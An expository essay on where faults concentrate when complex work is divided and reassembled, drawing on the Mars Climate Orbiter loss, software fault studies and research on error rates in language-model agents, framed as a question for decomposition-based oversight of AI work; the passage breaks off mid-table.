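# Where errors concentrate when complex work is split into pieces and reassembled

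## What counts as a fault inside a piece or between pieces

People divide work that is too large for one person. A software company gives parts of a program to different teams, a hospital hands a patient from one shift to the next, and a space agency buys a spacecraft from one firm and navigates it from somewhere else. When the pieces are put together, the whole can be wrong even though each piece looked right to the person who made it. Software engineers in particular have counted where the faults in divided work lie, and their counts disagree widely. They disagree partly because the projects differ and partly because the engineers drew the line between "inside a piece" and "between pieces" in different places.

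AI models already write programs and proofs longer than most people will ever read, and their supervisors may have to judge work they cannot take in whole. One proposal, decomposition-based oversight, is to divide such work into parts small enough for a person or a trusted model to judge. How well this can work depends on where the faults are, because someone who checks the parts one at a time has a fair chance of finding a fault inside a part, but a fault between two parts may not be visible in either.

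### A report by five people

Suppose five people write a report for a town council on whether to build a swimming pool. One forecasts attendance, one prices the construction, one estimates the running costs, one works out the financing, and the last writes the recommendation. Each chapter is a *component*, one piece of the divided task, and a reader can check it on its own. The *interface* between two chapters is everything that either writer assumes about the other's chapter, which includes much more than the figures they exchange. The person estimating running costs may assume that the attendance forecast covers a full year, includes children, will be ready by March, and already allows for bad summers.

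A *fault* is a defect in the work itself, such as a wrong sum or a wrong assumption. A *failure* is the wrong result that a fault produces when somebody uses the work, which here is a pool that the town cannot afford to heat. A fault may take years to produce a failure, and it never will if the council shelves the plan. Writers differ on how they use a third word, "error". In *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, a survey of faults in a very large program at AT&T, Perry and Stieg (1992) reserve it for the underlying cause that led someone to introduce a fault.

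The five authors could save themselves trouble by writing a *contract*, a statement of what each needs from the others and promises in return. For the attendance chapter, it might read "visits per calendar year, children included, by 1 March". A *component check* examines one chapter in isolation, ideally against the contract. An *integration check* examines chapters together, for instance by following one figure from the forecast through the running costs to the recommendation. Software teams separate their checks similarly. On the system that Perry and Stieg surveyed, testers tested isolated portions in a "capability test" and the entire system in a "system test", then ran the system for long periods under simulated load. In practice the phases overlapped, because different parts were ready at different times.

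### Three places for a fault

A *component fault* can be found by checking one piece against its own brief, without opening the others. A column of prices added up wrongly in the construction chapter is an example. An *interface fault* is a fault in how a component uses or assumes something outside itself. For example, the attendance chapter gives visits per week in term time, and the running-costs author multiplies that figure by 52. Each chapter may be correct on its own. A *decomposition fault* lies in the division of the task. Suppose nobody asked who owns the land. The five chapters can all be correct and consistent with one another, and the council will still approve a pool on a site it cannot buy. Comparing the chapters will not reveal the mistake, because none of them covers the land.

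Perry (2010) explains in *Where Do Most Software Flaws Come From?* that one of the most useful ways to manage the complexity of software is to separate the interfaces of components from their implementations, the code that does the work. A programmer can then rewrite a component's implementation freely as long as its interface stays the same. This gives programmers a practical reason to want to know whether a fault is in the interface or the implementation.

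Definitions of a fault between pieces vary, and *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) uses a strict one. The paper studies failures between cloud computing systems that separate teams develop and maintain. It defines a "cross-system interaction failure" as one caused by a discrepancy between two systems, neither of which is buggy by its own specification, so an engineer who inspects either one alone will find nothing wrong. The definition also excludes cases in which one system goes down by itself and another that depends on it then fails. In the pool report, a forecast that a colleague misreads would count, but one that never arrives because its author fell ill would not.

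The same study shows that components can contain other components. Each of the cloud systems consists of many components, and its developers run integration tests on them. Those tests cover interactions within the system but miss the ones that cross its boundary. Whether a test is a component check or an integration check therefore depends on how large a piece one has in mind, and so does the classification of many faults.

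### Common interface faults

The most obvious faults between pieces are mismatches of format or units. One author writes dates with the day first and another reads them with the month first, or one gives costs in thousands and another reads the figures as full amounts.

Mismatches of meaning are harder to spot because the data arrive intact, but the receiving piece misinterprets them. Tang and colleagues describe an outage at Google that began when a deregistered monitor reported a resource usage of 0. The system that sets quotas treated the 0 as the expected load of Google's User-ID service and cut that service's resources, and the outage spread to YouTube and Gmail. A smaller case involves Spark, a program for processing data, and HDFS, a system that stores files. HDFS gives compressed files a size of −1, which works if both sides know the convention. But Spark checks that the size of every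 file is zero or more, so jobs on compressed files crashed.

Timing can be wrong even when format and meaning are right. Flink, another data-processing program, gets its share of a computer cluster by requesting "containers" from a resource manager called YARN. Tang and colleagues describe a case in which Flink sent its request every 500 milliseconds. Its programmers had assumed that YARN would serve each request before the next went out, but large requests took longer. Flink then kept requesting the containers still pending plus a new batch, until thousands of requests overloaded YARN.

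Faults also arise when nobody is assigned a piece of work. If the attendance author and the running-costs author each assume that the other will allow for inflation, neither does. The line between this and a decomposition fault is not sharp. It seems reasonable to call it an interface fault if each side was wrong about what the other would do, and a decomposition fault if whoever drew up the plan never thought of the task.

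Finally, conflicting changes arise when people revise pieces in parallel. For example, the attendance author switches to a new opening date while the financing author is still building a loan schedule on the old one. Large software projects run this risk constantly. At AT&T, several releases of the same system were under way at once, each in a different phase. Perry and Stieg observe that this made the dependencies between releases, and the problems they bring, more acute.

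### The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter

The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter shows how hard it can be to say where a fault lies, even when investigators know exactly what went wrong. NASA launched the spacecraft in December 1998 to observe Martian weather and relay signals for a lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built it and operated it from Denver, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), NASA's lead centre for the programme, navigated it. On 23 September 1999 the Orbiter fired its main engine to enter orbit, lost contact as it passed behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than its navigators had predicted, and never regained it.

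NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes a mismatch of units between two programs. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning flywheels, which built up momentum as sunlight pressed on its lopsided solar array. Thrusters fired from time to time so that the wheels could shed this momentum, and each firing also nudged the spacecraft slightly off its path. A program on the ground, SM_FORCES (for "small forces"), calculated the impulse of each nudge (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, and the navigators used data from the file to work out the trajectory. SM_FORCES wrote the impulse in pound-seconds, but the navigation software treated the figures as newton-seconds. Since one pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, the navigators' model underestimated each nudge by a factor of about 4.45. The software on board the spacecraft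 did the same calculation in metric units and got it right.

The small mistakes added up over nine months. The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres on the first pass. After the spacecraft was lost, they recalculated with corrected values and got 57 kilometres. Engineers thought the lowest altitude it could survive was 80 kilometres.

For the first four months of the flight, the units fault did no harm. Many format errors, along with wrong specifications of the spacecraft's orientation, made the files unusable, so the navigators worked from the contractor's emails instead. The format errors were also interface faults, and they kept the units fault from taking effect or being noticed. Within about a week of receiving usable files, in April 1999, the team could see that the figures understated the effect of the thruster firings. But the navigators could directly measure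 only motion along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust acted at right angles to that line. They discussed the discrepancy by email but never entered it in the formal system for reporting problems.

NASA's board found that a Software Interface Specification, a contract in the sense above, required newton-seconds, and that the ground software did not follow it. The equivalent document for an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, shows how explicit such a contract could be. *Angular Momentum Desaturation File* (Ekelund, 1996) lays out the thruster file column by column. Columns 72 to 79 of each thruster's line hold the impulse per pulse in "Newton seconds", and the cover sheet has signature lines for engineers on the producing and receiving sides. Under failure protection and detection, the document lists "None." The file itself doesn't include the unit, only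 the label "IMPULSE BIT=" followed by a number. If the Orbiter's file had the same layout, nobody could have told from the file alone that the number was in the wrong unit.

Checking the component against its specification should have caught the fault before launch. According to NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for the agency's own staff, neither the programmers nor the testers of SM_FORCES used the specification properly. The investigation board's second report (NASA, 2000) adds that checks of the software module missed the error, as did later system-level checks of the navigation algorithms. The board saw no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

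A component fault is one that can be found by checking a component against its own specification. The fault in SM_FORCES fits that definition, because the program violated the written specification for its output and the repair belonged in SM_FORCES. But its figures were correct in pound-seconds, and they did damage only because another program read them as being in a different unit. Most people would call that an interface fault, so both descriptions fit the same piece of code. Tang and colleagues cite the Orbiter as a classic cross-system interaction failure, but it doesn't meet their own definition, because the board found that one of the two sides had violated its specification.

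Other accounts of the loss place the fault differently. JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* gives the preliminary finding that one team used English units and the other metric, which would fit a mistake on either side. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* reports that JPL's engineers mistook pound-seconds for newton-seconds, which places the mistake with the team that received the data. Hofstra University's *Notorious Software Errors*, a course slide, incorrectly says that the project never specified a system of measurement. In that case neither team would have broken any rule, and the loss would be a pure interface fault or the fault of whoever divided the work without a contract. A researcher who relied on the slide would therefore classify the accident differently from one who had read the board's report.

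The failure can also be counted as more than one fault. The board named one root cause and eight contributing causes, and several of the contributing causes belong between the pieces or in the division of the work. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft over once a day to cancel the momentum from sunlight, then dropped the plan without telling the navigators, and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The operations project had no mission assurance manager, and the board thought such a manager could have made sure that the thruster file met its specification. Shortly before arrival the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the trajectory, but nobody had done the analysis or written the procedures for it. NASA's rules define the root cause as the first event in the chain that someone could have controlled systematically. Under such a rule, the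 root cause will tend to be the original slip in the code rather than the missing test that came later.

Anyone who compiles fault statistics has to classify hundreds of such cases, usually choosing a single category for each. These choices directly affect the *interface share*, the percentage of a study's faults that are interface faults. Perry and Stieg cite earlier shares of 39 percent for the development of a medium-scale system and 68 percent for a large real-time system. They also note that two other studies with extensive fault categories defined interface faults relatively narrowly.

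## What arithmetic predicts when work is split

A small calculation makes the published interface shares easier to interpret. Suppose a job has *n* components, each right with probability *p*, and *m* interfaces, each right with probability *q*. If faults occur independently, the chance that the whole job has no faults is *pⁿ* × *qᵐ*.

Engineers use fuller versions of this formula to estimate how reliable a program will be. Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, describes a method that traces the path a program takes during a test and multiplies the reliabilities of the components along it. The formula in *On the Role of Search Budgets in Model-Based Software Refactoring Optimization* (2023) also includes the communication links, and gives more weight to the components and links that the program uses more.

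Connecting *n* components takes at least *n* − 1 interfaces, as in a chain where each component passes its result to the next, or in a tree. If every pair of components shares an interface, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The five chapters of the swimming-pool report could have between 4 and 10 interfaces, and a job with 20 components could have between 19 and 190.

If each component has a probability *p* = 0.99 of being right and each interface has a probability *q* = 0.98, the chance that all 20 components are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The chance that the interfaces are right too is about 0.56 if the same components are connected in a tree, which has 19 interfaces, and about 0.02 if every pair is connected, which takes 190.

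If each of *N* steps fails with probability ε, the chance of no failure is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN) and close to it when ε is small. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a short proof. Adding up the expected faults is therefore enough to estimate the chance of no failure. The tree has 0.2 expected component faults and 0.38 expected interface faults, so interfaces account for 66 percent of the total. With every pair connected, the expected faults are 0.2 and 3.8, and interfaces account for 95 percent. If interfaces were as reliable as components, they would still account for 49 percent in the tree and 90 percent with every pair connected. A high share of interface faults may therefore reflect a densely connected design rather than careless work at the boundaries.

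### How many interfaces a division creates

The same growth affects people who have to talk to each other. Northeastern University's *Combinatorial Explosion of Communication Channels*, a course note, points out that the number of possible channels grows as the square of the number of people, and recommends dividing a project into subprojects. Twenty people could form four groups of five. If everyone deals with everyone else in their group, and the four leaders also deal with one another, there are 46 channels instead of 190. With the same *p* and *q*, the chance that the whole is faultless rises from 0.02 to 0.32.

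Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, counted the turns taken by teams of AI agents (models that act over many steps with tools). The number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a large team multiplied the turns by about 3.3. That factor would be 2 if turns grew in proportion to the number of agents, and 4 if they grew in proportion to the number of pairs. But the curve is fitted to averages across very different team designs. Three-agent teams took about 11 turns when their members worked in isolation and about 26 when they debated.

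In most large systems, most pairs of parts interact little. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called such systems "nearly decomposable". Parts interact strongly within a subsystem and only weakly with parts elsewhere. He imagined a building with good insulation between rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles inside each room. Within hours the cubicles in a room reach about the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ for days. Over a short period, one can study a room almost as if the others did not exist, but weak links can matter eventually, as heat leaks between rooms. Simon thought that systems in which almost all parts are linked about equally were "far rarer and less typical", though he allowed that complex systems without a nearly decomposable structure might largely escape our observation and understanding.

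The number of links depends partly on where people divide the work. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The first way gave each processing step (reading lines of text, rearranging their words, alphabetising, printing) its own module, or component. Every module depended on how the program stored text in memory, so changing the storage format meant changing every module. The second way hid the format inside a storage module, which supplied characters to the others on request, so the same change affected only that module.

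Parnas noted that the two versions could be identical once assembled, so the number of interfaces depends on how the work is divided, not on the finished product. He was arguing for programs that are easier to change, develop and understand, and did not count faults. But hiding a decision should help with both *m* and *q*. If 20 modules all read and write the same tables, any module can disrupt any other, which makes 190 pairs. If one extra module handles all access to the tables, there are only 20 interfaces to it. Each interface is also simpler, because it consists of some function names and parameters rather than the layout of the tables.

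Splitting work does not by itself remove component faults. If each unit of work has a 1 percent chance of a fault, 20 units contain the same number of faults on average whether one person does them all or 20 people do one each, and the split adds interfaces where more faults can occur. Any benefit has to come from what the split makes possible, such as losing less work when something goes wrong. Simon illustrated this with two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and have a 1 percent chance of interruption at each part. One has to start again after any interruption and completes about 44 watches in a million attempts. The other builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces, finishes nine out of ten of them without interruption, and loses only the current one when interrupted. Simon estimated that the first needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Faults are less obvious than interruptions,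 so subassemblies limit the damage from them only if somebody finds the fault before the subassembly goes into the watch.

### When faults are not independent

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used small steps to make that kind of checking possible. Their task was a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, that takes over a million moves. A language model that errs on 1 percent of moves will, on average, fail after about 100. So they gave each move to a separate call of the model and sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability *pᵏ*/(*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*). For *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong move in a million, and a lead of four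 leaves about one in 96 million. Their system completed the puzzle without an error.

Voting lowers accuracy on a step where the right answer is in the minority. If the right answer comes up 40 percent of the time, a required lead of three votes selects it only 23 percent of the time. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two blocks of pieces. On the larger versions, OpenAI's o4-mini was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, and it kept giving the same wrong answers. An average error rate doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in a few steps. Over a hundred steps, an average error rate of 1 percent gives a 37 percent chance that all succeed if every step is equally reliable, but no chance if one step always fails and the rest never do.

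If faults tend to occur together, the whole set is more likely to be right than if they were independent, given the same error rate per component. Suppose that in one project out of 100 everyone misreads the brief and all 20 components are wrong, while in the other 99 projects they are all right. Each component is right 99 percent of the time, and so is the whole set. With independent faults, the whole set would be right only 82 percent of the time.

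If a single error is enough to spoil a task, an AI agent's chance of a faultless run depends only on how often it errs when everything so far is right, as Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make clear in deriving their own bound in *The Deterministic Horizon*. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, expect correlated errors to make agents' success fall faster as tasks get longer, because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". But when a single error spoils the task, a confused agent has already failed, so staying confused can't lower its chance of success any further. If agents do fail faster than the formula predicts, the cause has to be something else, such as an error rate that rises along the way.

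Researchers dispute whether an agent's risk of failure rises during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the risk is constant for each minute a human would need for the task. Under this hypothesis, the longest tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted more flexible curves to the data. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concludes that the risk probably falls during a task.

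*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curves, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 percent risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 20 percent. The average risk in the first minute is 10.5 percent. By the twentieth minute, almost all the runs that haven't failed are on easy tasks, so the average has fallen to about 1.3 percent, even though the risk on each task hasn't changed.

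Zhao's alternative is to run the same task repeatedly. If the risk per minute is constant within each task, succeeding twice on a 10-minute task should be as likely as succeeding once on a 20-minute task, even when tasks differ in difficulty. For five leading models in one set of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, two successes on the shorter task were more likely than one on the longer task. This could mean that the risk rises during a task, or that the time humans take is a poor guide to difficulty. In a later set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

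Guo and colleagues' puzzles give clearer evidence of a rising error rate. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved 78 percent of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34 percent of those that needed 30. If the error rate per move were constant, it would have solved 0.78³, or 47 percent, of the 30-move puzzles, and more than that if some puzzles were easier than others. Many tasks, however, don't require exact tracking of a changing state, as these puzzles do. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the constant-risk formula as a baseline for a set of math problems but notes that many of them depend on finding one correct simplification rather than completing a long derivation without errors.

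A result can also be right even when the work contains faults, because some faults cancel out. If the attendance forecast is a tenth too high and the running-costs author trims it by a tenth to be safe, the final figure is almost right. Later steps may also correct earlier errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models this with a hub that receives every worker's output and detects each error with a fixed probability. Twenty workers who are each wrong 1 percent of the time produce a faulty result 18 percent of the time, but if the hub catches and corrects 80 percent of errors, this falls to 4 percent.

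The measured benefits of correction are smaller. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose members or coordinator cross-checked the work made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. When o4-mini's votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had it predict several moves ahead, which sometimes exposed a mistake in the first move. The model could then solve puzzles with up to 13 pieces on each side, compared with 11 when it took each move in isolation.

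### How checking changes the interface share

Suppose a project begins with 100 component faults and 25 interface faults, so interface faults make up 20 percent of the total. The team tests each component alone, which removes 80 percent of the component faults and none of the interface faults. That leaves 20 component faults and 25 interface faults. The total has fallen from 125 to 45, but the interface share has risen to 56 percent, even though the interfaces are no worse. A high interface share late in a project can simply mean that the component tests worked.

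The interface share for this one project depends on which faults are counted. It would be zero in a log of the faults found by component checks, 20 percent in a complete history, and 56 percent in a list begun after the component checks. The share also depends on how good the checks are. From the same starting point, checks that remove 61 percent of component faults leave an interface share of 39 percent, and checks that remove 88 percent leave 68 percent. Those are the two earlier shares that Perry and Stieg cite. The two systems may well have differed in other ways, but better component checks alone could produce a gap that large.

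Component checks can also catch some interface faults, especially when there is a contract to check against, as there was for the Orbiter's thruster file. If the checks in the example also removed a fifth of the interface faults, 20 faults of each kind would remain and the share would be 50 percent. Integration checks lower the share again. If the first round of checks removed no interface faults and a second round, of integration checks, removed 80 percent of them, 20 component faults and 5 interface faults would remain. The share would return to its original 20 percent, with a fifth as many faults in total.

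### Share, fault rate and harm

The interface share is the proportion of counted faults that occur at interfaces. Measuring how likely a particular interface is to be faulty requires a *fault rate*, the number of faults per unit of opportunity. Neither measures harm, since one fault may do more damage than fifty others. The table uses the 20 component faults and 25 interface faults left after the component checks, along with some invented details.

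| Measure | Components | Interfaces | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faults | 44% | 56% | Interfaces |
| Faults per component or interface (20 components, 50 interfaces) | 1.0 | 0.5 | Components |
| Faults per thousand lines (40,000 lines inside components, 5,000 lines handling interfaces) | 0.5 | 5.0 | Interfaces |
| Total harm (10 hours lost per component fault, 4 per interface fault) | 200 hours | 100 hours | Components |

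The two fault rates rank interfaces and components in opposite orders because one counts faults per place and the other counts faults per line of code. An interface in this example has only 100 lines and a component has 2,000, so interfaces have fewer faults per place but more per line. A team deciding what to check next would also need to know how much work each check takes and how many faults it is likely to find.

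Harm is hard to estimate, and some reliability models rely on assumptions that avoid the problem. Pai describes one of the earliest, the Jelinski-Moranda model of 1972, which treats every remaining fault as equally likely to cause a failure. If that were true, and all failures were equally serious, any group's share of the faults would also be its share of the harm. But on the Mars Climate Orbiter, one units error did far more damage than the many format errors in the same files.

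## Fault counts from software projects

Perry and Stieg cite two earlier interface shares, and the lower, 39 percent, comes from a program for planning satellite missions. *Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1982) analyses the faults that its programmers corrected between August 1977 and May 1980, from coding through testing and acceptance into maintenance. The program had about 90,000 lines, mostly FORTRAN. Its developers knew satellite software well, but this kind of program was new to them and its requirements kept changing. They adapted many of its modules from older projects.

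A module here is a single subroutine, function or main program, and 258 of the 370 modules had no more than 50 executable lines. Programmers filled in a form describing each correction they made, and Basili and Perricone used the forms to sort the faults, which they call "errors", into five classes. They counted 215 faults in 96 of the modules. Interface faults were the largest class, with 39 percent, followed by wrong calculations (19 percent), wrong control flow (16 percent), misuse of data, such as a wrong array subscript (14 percent), and failure to initialise data (11 percent).

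Basili and Perricone define interface faults as those associated with "structures existing outside the module's local environment but which the module used". Examples are a wrong subroutine call and a wrong declaration of a COMMON block, an area of memory that several FORTRAN modules share. Their definitions of the fault classes are rough, and they warn that another analyst might have sorted the faults differently. Of the 87 interface faults, 33 were omissions, such as a parameter missing from a call. In new modules, omissions made up 27 of the 50 interface faults. Omissions are hard to spot for someone who reads only the calling module, because the code there may look correct.

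### Why most repairs needed only one module

Basili and Perricone also found that programmers could correct 89 percent of the faults by changing a single module. This is compatible with the large number of interface faults, because the class of a fault depends on what the faulty code refers to, not on how many modules the repair changes. The Mars Climate Orbiter's units fault, for example, needed a repair only in the program that wrote the thruster figures. But to notice such a fault, somebody has to know what the other program expects.

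The 89 percent therefore measures how local the repairs were, not how many faults a reader could have found by looking at one module at a time.

The two percentages are also based on different counts. For the interface share, Basili and Perricone counted every faulty piece of code separately. For the 89 percent, they merged pieces that had the same mistake, so one wrong formula copied into three modules counted once instead of three times. Merging reduced 211 faults to 174. Of these, 155 affected one module each, and the other 19 affected two to five modules each, for a total of 56 modules.

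The interface faults were not simply the ones that needed repairs in several modules, because at least 27 of the 87 needed a repair in only one. That minimum assumes that all 56 faults needing repairs in several modules were interface faults, along with the four faults that Basili and Perricone left out of this tally. The real number is probably much higher.

Merging would remove 37 duplicates and also change the interface share, but the published figures don't show in which direction. The share would fall from 39 to about 27 percent if all the duplicates were interface faults, and rise to about 47 percent if none were.

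### Familiar work and misunderstood specifications

Basili and Perricone compared the planning program with a more typical satellite ground-support system from the same organisation, this time classifying faults by origin instead of by the five classes above. In the planning program, 48 percent of the faults came from wrong or misinterpreted requirements or functional specifications. In the ground-support system, 72 percent of the faults other than clerical slips lay in the design or implementation of a single component. They attribute the difference to the developers' experience with ground-support systems. The developers understood the design well, the requirements were more stable, and any reused code came from similar systems.

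The 48 percent can't be meaningfully added to the 39 percent for interfaces, because the two figures come from different ways of sorting the same faults. Like the Orbiter's units fault, a misread specification can count as either a component fault or an interface fault. The module violates its own specification, but that specification describes what the rest of the program expects from it, so the programmer has also made a wrong assumption about the other modules.

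An older IBM study, Endres's *An analysis of errors and their causes in system programs* (1975), gave a similar figure. It examined faults found during internal testing of the DOS/VS operating system. According to a later summary, *Bugs, errors and causes from an 1975 paper*, the system had about 500 modules, and 432 of the 740 problems found were program errors. Basili and Perricone report that 46 percent of the errors involved misunderstanding a module's functional specification. Because the IBM modules were much longer and written in assembly language, Basili and Perricone took the agreement as support for a general rule that most faults come from inadequate or misinterpreted specifications, whatever the environment. But neither 46 nor 48 percent is a majority, and their own ground-support system is a counterexample.

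Nakajo's 1991 study of two system products and two firmware products also found errors caused by misunderstandings. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's summary, *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022), two major patterns of error came from misunderstood hardware or software interfaces. Two other common sources were misconceptions about what the system or a module was supposed to do.

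Faults from wrong or misunderstood requirements or specifications can take a long time to correct. They made up 16 of the 27 faults in the planning program's five most fault-prone modules. In the two new modules among these five, all eight such faults took more than three days each to correct, while the other four faults took an hour or less.

### A release of an AT&T system

The 68 percent that Perry and Stieg cite comes from an earlier analysis of a large real-time system, which Perry and Evangelist (1987) completed in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults* after a first report in 1985. Some sources give the figure as 66 percent, but Perry, who co-wrote both reports, later gave it as 68. Perry and Evangelist defined an interface fault as Basili and Perricone did, and they counted each fault equally, regardless of how much trouble it caused.

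Perry and Stieg's survey at AT&T was partly meant to fill that gap. It covered one release of a system with more than a million lines of C, where 15 to 20 percent of the code in each release was new. They sent questionnaires to the people responsible for that release's fault reports. Design and coding faults, which they surveyed in depth, made up 28.8 percent of the reports. Most of the others concerned the testing, duplicated an earlier report, or did not describe a fault.

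Interface faults made up 49 percent of the design and coding faults, or about 14 percent of all the reports. When Perry and Stieg weighted each fault from 1 to 4 by how hard it was to find, the interface share was 50 percent. When they weighted each fault by the time needed to fix it, using rough averages of 1, 3, 15 and 30 days for four bands of difficulty, the share was 56 percent. On these figures, an interface fault took about a third longer to fix than an implementation fault, their term for a fault within a module.

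The answers have several weaknesses. Only about 68 percent of the questionnaires came back, and Perry and Stieg discarded 6 percent of these because the respondents had little confidence in their answers. Replies were voluntary and anonymous, and management did not allow checks on their accuracy. Respondents had to recall faults they had fixed one to nine months earlier. They also had to choose one of 22 fault types, and some may have chosen a general type near the top of the list when a more specific one further down fit better. Weiss (1979), by contrast, verified a project's fault data by interviewing developers while the project was under way.

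The fault reports also began only with testing. By then, developers had dealt informally with problems that came up during design and coding, and the code had gone through formal reviews and unit tests. Those checks may have removed many component faults, raising the share of interface faults in the reports.

### Recounting the AT&T faults

Perry and Stieg classify six of the 22 fault types as implementation faults and the other 16 as interface faults, but they call this division rough. Some of the interface types could easily occur inside one module. For example, a programmer can mishandle an error or forget to release memory without making a wrong assumption about any other component. The table separates these doubtful types from the rest.

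| Group | Fault types, with their percentages of design and coding faults | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly between components | Interface complexity (11.4), unexpected dependencies (8.0), change coordination (4.9), concurrent work in other releases (4.4), functionality outside the module (3.6), misused or unsupported primitives (3.0), unknown interactions (0.7), communication protocol (0.4) | 36.4% |
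| Doubtful | Race conditions (4.3), data design and use (3.4), error handling (3.3), resource allocation (1.5), complexity of the change-management system (0.3) | 12.8% |
| Implementation | Functionality inside the module or subsystem (25.0), low-level logic (7.9), design or code complexity (7.7), other (5.8), language pitfalls (3.5), performance (0.9) | 50.8% |

Without the doubtful types, the interface share falls from 49 to about 36 percent. There is more reason to count race conditions than the others, since they arise when parts of a program share data without coordinating properly, and including them would bring the share to about 41 percent. A much narrower definition that counted only badly structured interfaces, functionality outside the module, primitives and protocols would give about 18 percent.

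A recount can also raise the share of interface faults. The largest implementation type covers functionality "within the module or subsystem", and a subsystem in a system this large may contain many modules. Some of those faults may have been interface faults between modules of the same subsystem.

Under the narrower count, interface faults still took about a fifth longer to fix, on average, than the remaining types. With Perry and Stieg's own weights for fixing time, the types in the first row account for about 41 percent of the effort and 36 percent of the faults.

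### Causes and prevention

Respondents to the AT&T survey also chose an underlying cause for each fault. Perry and Stieg report that 79.6 percent of the faults due to incomplete or omitted requirements were interface faults, compared with 44.5 percent of those due to ambiguous requirements. They conclude that ambiguity tends to cause implementation faults and that missing information tends to cause interface faults.

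The 79.6 percent conflicts with a more detailed table in the same paper, which breaks down each cause by fault type. In that table, omitted requirements account for 5.4 percent of all faults. Types that Perry and Stieg class as implementation make up 2.4 of those points, including 1.3 for functionality inside the module. Interface faults make up the other 3.0 points, or 56 percent of the faults caused by omitted requirements. Leaving the 1.3 points out of the implementation total raises the interface share to 79.6 percent, so the published figure is probably a mistake. For the other nine causes, the two tables agree to within half a percentage point.

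With the corrected figure, missing requirements still lead to interface faults more often than ambiguous requirements do, but the difference is much smaller. "Submitted under duress" becomes the cause whose faults were most often interface faults, at 63.1 percent. Respondents chose it when they had submitted a solution they knew was wrong, generally because of the schedule. The most common cause was an incomplete or omitted design, which led to interface and implementation faults about equally often.

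Respondents' most frequent choice for preventing faults was the "application walk-through", an informal review of how the processes and data in the application interact, which they favoured for 24.5 percent of all faults. They favoured formal interface specifications, which are contracts in a precise notation, for only 7.2 percent, and 73.6 percent of those were interface faults. Combined, the survey's figures imply that respondents thought walk-throughs the best remedy for about 24 percent of interface faults and formal interface specifications the best for about 11 percent. These are opinions about faults the respondents had already fixed, and the survey did not test any of the remedies. Perry and Stieg suggest that the preference for walk-throughs over formal specifications may partly reflect a general bias against formal methods in the United States.

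### Reused components in Ada

A later study from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center found a much lower share of interface faults. *An Analysis of Errors in a Reuse-Oriented Development Environment* (Thomas, Delis and Basili, 1997) examined seven simulators written in Ada. The simulators had 3,259 components, nearly half of which the developers had reused unchanged. Developers reported 916 faults from unit testing through acceptance testing, and 17.5 percent of them were interface faults.

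The language may be part of the reason. An Ada compiler checks each call against the routine's declared parameters, so it would have rejected many wrong calls before the count began. FORTRAN compilers of the 1970s generally did not check calls between separately compiled routines. The developers also knew this type of program well. Only 5.7 percent of the faults came from requirements or functional specifications, compared with 48 percent in the satellite-planning program.

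Yet each fault in the Ada projects required changes to about 1.7 components on average, compared with 1.2 modules in the planning program, even though the planning program's share of interface faults was more than twice as large. This is another reason not to use the number of modules changed as a measure of interface faults.

The interface share also depended on how the developers had obtained a component. It was 14.1 percent for new components, 17.7 percent for extensively modified ones, 31.2 percent for slightly modified ones and 12.1 percent for those reused unchanged. Thomas and colleagues infer that slight modifications often involve the interface. But slightly modified components had only somewhat more interface faults per thousand statements than new ones (about 2.3 compared with 1.8), and less than half as many other faults (5.1 compared with 11.2). Much of the difference in interface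 share therefore came from the lower number of other faults.

Slightly modified components had the smallest share of faults that escaped unit testing. System and acceptance tests revealed 43 percent of their faults, compared with 69 percent for new components. This is the opposite of what one would expect if component checks miss interface faults. Thomas and colleagues think the changes to these components were of a kind that unit tests detect well. They do not report which types of fault escaped, so unit tests may still have missed most of the interface faults.

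### Module size and fault density

Basili and Perricone found that longer modules had fewer faults per line than shorter ones. They had expected at least as many, since the longer modules were also more complex.

| Executable lines in module | Modules | Modules with a fault | Faults per thousand executable lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 258 | 49 (19%) | 16.0 |
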